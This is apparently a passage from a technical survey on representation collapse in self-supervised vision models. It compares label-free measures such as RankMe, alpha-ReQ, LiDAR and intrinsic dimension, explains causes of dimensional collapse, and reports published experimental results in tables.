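In another experiment, Kappiyath and colleagues kept I-JEPA's teacher, added noise to the positions of the hidden patches, and then added EBReg. The effective rank of the representations rose from 527 to 957, but linear-probe accuracy rose only from 79.33% to 79.41%. A large gain in rank can bring almost no gain in accuracy when the representations are not severely collapsed.

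## Measurements of collapse in trained models

Researchers can measure collapse from a network's outputs without labels, so they can check for it during training. Each measure reduces a matrix of outputs, with one row per image, to a curve or a single number, which loses information. The result depends on whether the rows come from the encoder, the projector or a softmax.

### The standard deviation of each coordinate

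To test for collapse, Chen and He averaged the standard deviations of the coordinates of SimSiam's normalized projections. They derived the value expected without collapse, $1/\sqrt d$, by assuming that the $d$ coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution before normalization. Such a vector has a length of about $\sqrt d$, so scaling it to length 1 divides each coordinate by about $\sqrt d$. For SimSiam's 2,048 outputs, the expected value is about 0.022.

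The total variance of normalized outputs depends only on the length of their average, so the test mainly measures how close the average output is to zero. Very different arrangements of outputs have an average near zero. The table gives the averaged standard deviation for five arrangements with $d = 2{,}048$.

| Outputs | Directions of variation | Average standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 |
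| Spread evenly over the sphere | 2,048 | 0.0221 |
| Half at $(1,\dots,1)/\sqrt d$, half at the opposite point | 1 | 0.0221 |
| All 2,048 one-hot vectors, equally often | 2,047 | 0.0221 |
| Two one-hot vectors, equally often | 1 | 0.0005 |

The two opposite points are an extreme dimensional collapse, and the test gives them the healthy value. The equally used one-hot vectors also get this value. Each coordinate is 1 for a share $1/d$ of the images and 0 for the rest, so its standard deviation is

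$$\sqrt{\frac1d\left(1-\frac1d\right)} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

The test therefore cannot detect whether outputs are one-hot or how strongly a softmax temperature has sharpened them. It does detect one-hot collapse, because its value falls towards 0 when the inputs share only a few one-hot vectors.

### Correlations and singular values

Hua and colleagues measured both correlations and standard deviations in the CIFAR-10 experiment with 128 projector outputs. They defined correlation strength as the average absolute correlation between pairs of different coordinates. They did not scale the outputs to length 1, so the healthy standard deviation is 1.

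| Change to the outputs | Standard deviation | Correlation strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Fixed variance | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fixed variance, correlations removed | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Neither the standard deviation nor the correlation strength is enough alone to identify collapse. The standard deviation is the same in the last two rows, although the outputs in the middle row are almost copies of a single coordinate. The correlation strength is low in the first row, although the outputs have collapsed completely. Removing the correlations helped wider networks more, raising linear-probe accuracy by 3 points with two outputs and by 14 points with 128.

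Average correlation is also a weak test for milder collapse. If 128-dimensional embeddings evenly fill a randomly oriented 64-dimensional subspace, half of the directions are missing, but the average absolute correlation between coordinates is only about 0.07. The singular values of the covariance matrix reveal the loss, because 64 of them are zero.

Jing and colleagues used the singular values to find the missing directions in SimCLR's projections. Later studies compare methods in the same way. For instance, *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that a variational version of SimCLR had nearly twice as many dominant directions as ordinary SimCLR on CIFAR-100.

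### Why contrastive training loses directions

Jing and colleagues found two causes of dimensional collapse by analysing linear networks trained with a contrastive loss. The loss uses a softmax over samples with the temperature fixed at 1.

Strong augmentation is one cause. For a network with a single weight matrix $W$, gradient descent follows

$$\dot W = WX,\qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1,$$

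where $\hat\Sigma_0$ measures how much different images vary and $\hat\Sigma_1$ how much the views of one image vary, both weighted by the softmax probabilities. If views vary more than images along some direction, $X$ has a negative eigenvalue there and the weights shrink towards zero. Jing and colleagues simulated this with a 16-by-16 weight matrix and noise on 8 of the 16 input coordinates. Strong noise made some of the singular values of $W$ vanish.

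The other cause is depth, which can remove directions even when augmentation is weak. With two weight matrices, the singular vectors of one layer line up with those of the next. The singular values $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ of an aligned pair then grow as

$$\dot\sigma_1 = c\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \dot\sigma_2 = c\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2,$$

where $c$ is the strength of $X$ along that direction. Larger values grow faster. Suppose $c$ is constant and equal for two directions, and both layers start at 1 in one direction and at 0.5 in the other. By the time the stronger direction reaches 10 in each layer, the weaker one has only reached 0.58. The output is the product of the two layers, so the ratio between the directions has grown from 4 to about 300. In real training, $c$ shrinks as the softmax learns to separate the images, so weak directions may never catch up.

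A high learning rate can also cause collapse. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, proved that the gradient of the contrastive loss is zero when all outputs are equal or lie on one line through the origin. They ran gradient descent on this loss for 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with the softmax temperature τ set to 0.1. The points spread out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 but collapsed onto a line at a rate of 1. By their approximate analysis, the average output shifts least at a learning rate of τ/2, so a lower temperature requires smaller steps. The simulation has no network, so it does not give a safe learning rate for SimCLR.

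### RankMe

To compare many training runs, researchers need a single number instead of a curve. Counting the nonzero singular values does not work well, because rounding errors decide which values are exactly zero. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *RankMe*, used the exponential of an entropy instead:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}+\epsilon,$$

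where $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the output matrix and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. RankMe is 1 if only one singular value is nonzero and equals the number of outputs if all are the same.

Suppose a model's outputs have four singular values: 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.3, so the first value's share is 0.77 and each of the others' is 0.077. The entropy of these shares is 0.79, which gives a RankMe of $e^{0.79} \approx 2.2$, although the plain rank is 4. Assuming the average output is zero, other effective ranks give different values for the same outputs.

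| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Plain rank | 4 |
| Directions needed for 99% of the variance | 3 |
| RankMe | 2.2 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the variances | 1.2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.06 |
| Total variance divided by the largest variance | 1.03 |

The last three use variances instead of singular values, so weak directions count for less. Effective ranks from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. RankMe also does not subtract the average output. If outputs have a variance of 1 in each of 128 directions, adding the same vector of length 100 to every output lowers RankMe from 128 to about 30.

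Garrido and colleagues justify the measure with an argument about linear probes. A probe multiplies the representations by a weight matrix, which cannot raise their rank, and adds an offset, which can raise it by at most 1. If the matrix of correct labels has a higher rank than the probe's output, the probe cannot reproduce it exactly. This limits how closely a probe can fit the labels as numbers, but classification only requires the right class to have the highest score. Two directions can be enough for that, as the example of classes on a circle showed, so a low rank makes classification harder but not impossible.

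Garrido and colleagues trained 110 ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with five methods and computed RankMe, an estimate of effective rank, on the projector's output for 25,600 images. Within each method, encoders with a higher RankMe tended to be more accurate, both on ImageNet and on other datasets. Among the VICReg encoders, however, the most accurate on a car-classification dataset did not have the highest rank. They therefore call a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and recommend comparing only runs of the same method.

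The RankMe paper also reports a Pearson correlation above 0.99 between the rank of a model's embeddings on ImageNet and their rank on other datasets. This shows that rank on ImageNet predicts rank on other datasets, but it doesn't show that rank predicts accuracy. Thilak, Huang and colleagues at Apple later measured the correlation between RankMe and accuracy and found that it was much lower.

### α-ReQ

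α-ReQ measures how fast the spectrum decays. It assumes that the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix follows a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha},$$

and estimates α as the negative slope of a straight line fitted to the eigenvalues on logarithmic axes. If α = 0, all directions have equal variance. If α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first. *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022) found that values near 1 went with better accuracy on later tasks across several architectures and training objectives.

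Garrido and colleagues did not find this trend in their models. When they measured α on the projector's output, accuracy instead tended to rise as α fell towards 0, where the spectrum is flat. The power law also fitted collapsed outputs poorly, because their spectrum is a plateau followed by a sharp drop. A line fitted only to the plateau has a slope near 0, so the collapse can't be detected from that slope.

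Both measures can help choose a training setting without labels. The table shows ImageNet linear-probe accuracy for the setting chosen with labels, the one with the highest RankMe, and the one chosen by α-ReQ.

| Setting varied | Softmax runs over | Chosen with labels | RankMe | α-ReQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR temperature | samples | 68.5% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| DINO teacher temperature | output coordinates | 72.3% | 72.2% | 71.7% |
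| DINO student temperature | output coordinates | 72.4% | 72.4% | 66.2% |
| VICReg covariance weight | no softmax | 68.2% | 67.8% | 67.9% |

RankMe identified nearly the best temperatures for DINO. For SimCLR, the temperature with the highest rank gave accuracy 1.4 points below the best, so rank alone does not identify the best temperature for a softmax over samples. Garrido and colleagues chose DINO's temperatures equally well using the rank of the prototype matrix, which can be computed without images.

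### LiDAR

RankMe counts every direction in which outputs vary, even if the variation says nothing about the image. A linear layer can stretch any direction and so change the spectrum at will, and a network with random weights can have a high rank. Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR*, count only the directions that distinguish images from one another. They treat each image as a class of its own and its views as the members. Let $\mu_x$ be the average output over the views of image $x$, and $\mu$ the average over all images. The two covariance matrices are

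$$\Sigma_b = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mu_x-\mu)(\mu_x-\mu)^{\top}\big],\qquad \Sigma_w = \mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu_x)(z-\mu_x)^{\top}\big]+\delta I,$$

where $z$ is the output for one view and $\delta$ is a small constant. LiDAR is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2},$$

after dividing them by their sum.

Suppose the variance between images is 1, 1 and 0.01 along three directions, and the variance between views of one image is 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The total variances are 1.1, 1.1 and 1.01, so RankMe is almost 3. The LiDAR eigenvalues are 10, 10 and 0.01, which give an effective rank of 2.0. The third direction varies almost entirely because of cropping and recolouring, so it adds almost nothing to LiDAR's effective rank.

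Thilak and colleagues trained many models with each method on ImageNet and compared each measure's ranking of the models with their ranking by linear-probe accuracy. They used the Kendall correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they agree on none.

| Method | RankMe | RankMe on augmented images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
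| I-JEPA, settings varied on a grid | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, settings drawn at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

data2vec, like I-JEPA, predicts the representations of hidden regions. LiDAR was clearly better in every row except the one with random settings. In that row, RankMe had a correlation of 0.83, but a high correlation does not guarantee a good choice of model. The model with the highest RankMe scored 53.4%, while the best model scored 69.0%. The model with the highest LiDAR scored 61.2% with the student's outputs and 66.9% with the teacher's.

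The relation between rank and accuracy can also change during training. In I-JEPA, the rank rose early and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked long after the rank did. In VICReg, RankMe's correlation with accuracy fell from 0.45 after 20 epochs to 0.21 after 100, while LiDAR's rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

LiDAR needs many views of each image, usually 10 or 50. It also depends on how a method makes its views, which makes comparisons between methods difficult. For VICReg, LiDAR worked well on the encoder's output but correlated negatively with accuracy on high-dimensional projector outputs.

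### Rank across many published models

The results so far compare runs of one method. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested the measures on 260 published vision models, both supervised and self-supervised. They computed each measure on the encoder's output, because published models rarely include the projector, and calculated its Spearman correlation with the accuracy of a linear classifier. The Spearman correlation also compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

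| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RankMe divided by the number of outputs | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |

RankMe was a weak predictor. Dividing it by the number of outputs removed its positive correlation, which suggests that RankMe mostly reflected the size of the representation. α-ReQ had no significant correlation on nearly all datasets, and its value depended on which part of the spectrum the line was fitted to. These results are consistent with Garrido and colleagues' warning against comparing different methods by rank.

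Intrinsic dimension was the most reliable predictor, and lower values went with higher accuracy. The estimate uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a space of many dimensions these distances are nearly equal. Under the standard assumptions, the estimate for $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(r_2(i)/r_1(i))}.$$

Intrinsic dimension is still a poor test for collapse. Representations that have collapsed onto a line have an intrinsic dimension of 1, which would be an excellent score if lower were always better. The negative correlation holds among published models, nearly all of which work.

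### Diverse overall, constant within each category

*When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing* describes a network that passed both a linear probe and a rank test but had lost nearly all the information it needed. The data were 57,903 scientific articles, each split into parts such as its claims, methods and results. The network learned to predict the representation of one hidden part from the others, with a moving-average teacher and no softmax in the loss.

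A linear probe identified which of 488 fields an article belonged to with 87.1% accuracy, and the effective rank of the representations was between 18 and 47 out of 128. The researchers then used each prediction to search for the matching part among all the articles. They scored the search in bits, where guessing gives 0 and always ranking the right article first gives 14.4. The network scored 0.00. Averaging the input features of the visible parts, with no training, scored 14.28, and an ordinary keyword search scored 14.34.

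The researchers found that the identity of the article accounted for 86.05% of the variance in the input features, and the type of part, such as claim or method, for 0.40%. In the trained representations, the article accounted for 0.39% and the type of part for 99.61%. The network had learned to distinguish a claim from a method but not one article's claim from another's. Its predictions for 4,000 different articles had an effective rank of only 1.9.

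The loss allows the teacher to give every part of one type the same vector. The network receives the type of the hidden part as an input, so the student can then predict that vector exactly, and the loss is 0. Knowing which article the part came from would not improve the prediction.

The rank can fail to reveal the collapse in such a case. Suppose 99.61% of the variance lies in two directions, enough to separate three types, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 126. RankMe is then about 15, because it uses singular values rather than variances, and the 126 weak directions contribute a third of the sum of the singular values. The exponential of the entropy of the variances is only 2.1. A linear probe can also fail to reveal the collapse. It can amplify small differences, so even 0.39% of the variance may be enough to identify a field.

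In a revised training setup, a contrastive loss recovered 14.36 bits, while regression recovered 0.31 with everything else unchanged, so the loss was decisive there. Other changes also contributed to the repair, because a contrastive loss had not helped in the original setup, where telling the types apart was enough to reject most negatives. The study used one dataset. The representations, when averaged over each part, already had a low rank before training, so the network may have failed to learn the articles' identities rather than lost them. Dividing the variance requires knowing the categories in advance, which is often impossible for ordinary images.

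### Rank in the projector's last layer

Measured collapse also depends on the layer. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without a projector and found that the encoder's representations collapsed along some directions only when there was no projector. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* repeated the comparison with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 and again found that the singular values of the encoder's output dropped sharply without a projector.

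According to the study, rank is lost mainly in the last layer, whose output enters the loss. If the model has a projector, researchers discard this layer after training; otherwise, it is the last layer of the encoder. The contrastive loss itself reduces correlations between output dimensions. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the covariance matrix of the projector's output was close to diagonal, and the encoder's output was also partly decorrelated.

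If the explanation is right, regularizing the last layer should be enough. Penalizing only that layer's weights raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by more than one percentage point and worked better than WeRank, an earlier method that penalizes the weights of every layer. The supporting mathematics treats the final layers as linear and leaves out normalization, so the evidence is stronger for where the collapse occurs than for why it occurs.

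Jing and colleagues' method, DirectCLR, has no trained projector and applies the contrastive loss to only part of the representation vector. The ResNet's shortcut connections, which carry earlier features forward, keep the rest of the vector varied. On ImageNet, DirectCLR outperformed SimCLR with a linear projector.

A low rank at the projector's output therefore does not mean the encoder has collapsed to the same degree. Garrido and colleagues used the projector's rank to predict the encoder's accuracy, while Arputharaj and colleagues measured the encoder itself, so their results are not directly comparable.

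### Which measure detects which collapse

Softmax outputs need a measure that separates sharpness from variety. DINO's entropy and KL test does not always do so, and neither does a histogram of the entropies of SEM's groups. The entropy of the average output and the average entropy of the individual outputs do so together, and their difference gives a single number:

$$h(\bar p) - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N h(p_i).$$

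The entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the outputs equals the average KL divergence of the individual outputs from their average. This difference is 0 exactly when all outputs are the same, whether they are flat, one-hot or in between, and $\ln K$ when the outputs are one-hot and spread equally over all $K$ prototypes. It also reveals duplicate prototypes, because it is at most $\ln(K/r)$ if the prototypes come in groups of $r$ identical vectors. A high temperature also lowers the difference without any collapse, so its value can only be interpreted together with the temperature.

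In the table, the columns for uniform and one-hot collapse assume that the measure is applied to the softmax outputs themselves.

| Measure | Complete collapse | Dimensional collapse | Uniform collapse | One-hot collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of normalized outputs | yes, 0 | not reliably | yes, 0 | yes, 0 or close to it |
| Correlation between coordinates | no | only if severe | no | no |
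| Singular values of the covariance matrix | yes, all 0 | yes, many near 0 | yes, all 0 | yes, few or none above 0 |
| RankMe | yes, 1 | yes, low | yes, 1 | yes, 1 or slightly more |
| Explained variance (AUC) | no, undefined | yes, high | no, undefined | only if inputs share several vectors |
| α-ReQ | no | not reliably | no | no |
| LiDAR | no, undefined | yes, low | no, undefined | only if inputs share several vectors |
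| Teacher entropy and KL divergence | not reliably | no | yes, entropy $\ln K$ and KL 0 | not reliably |
| Entropy of the average minus average entropy | yes, 0 | no | yes, 0 | yes, 0 or low |
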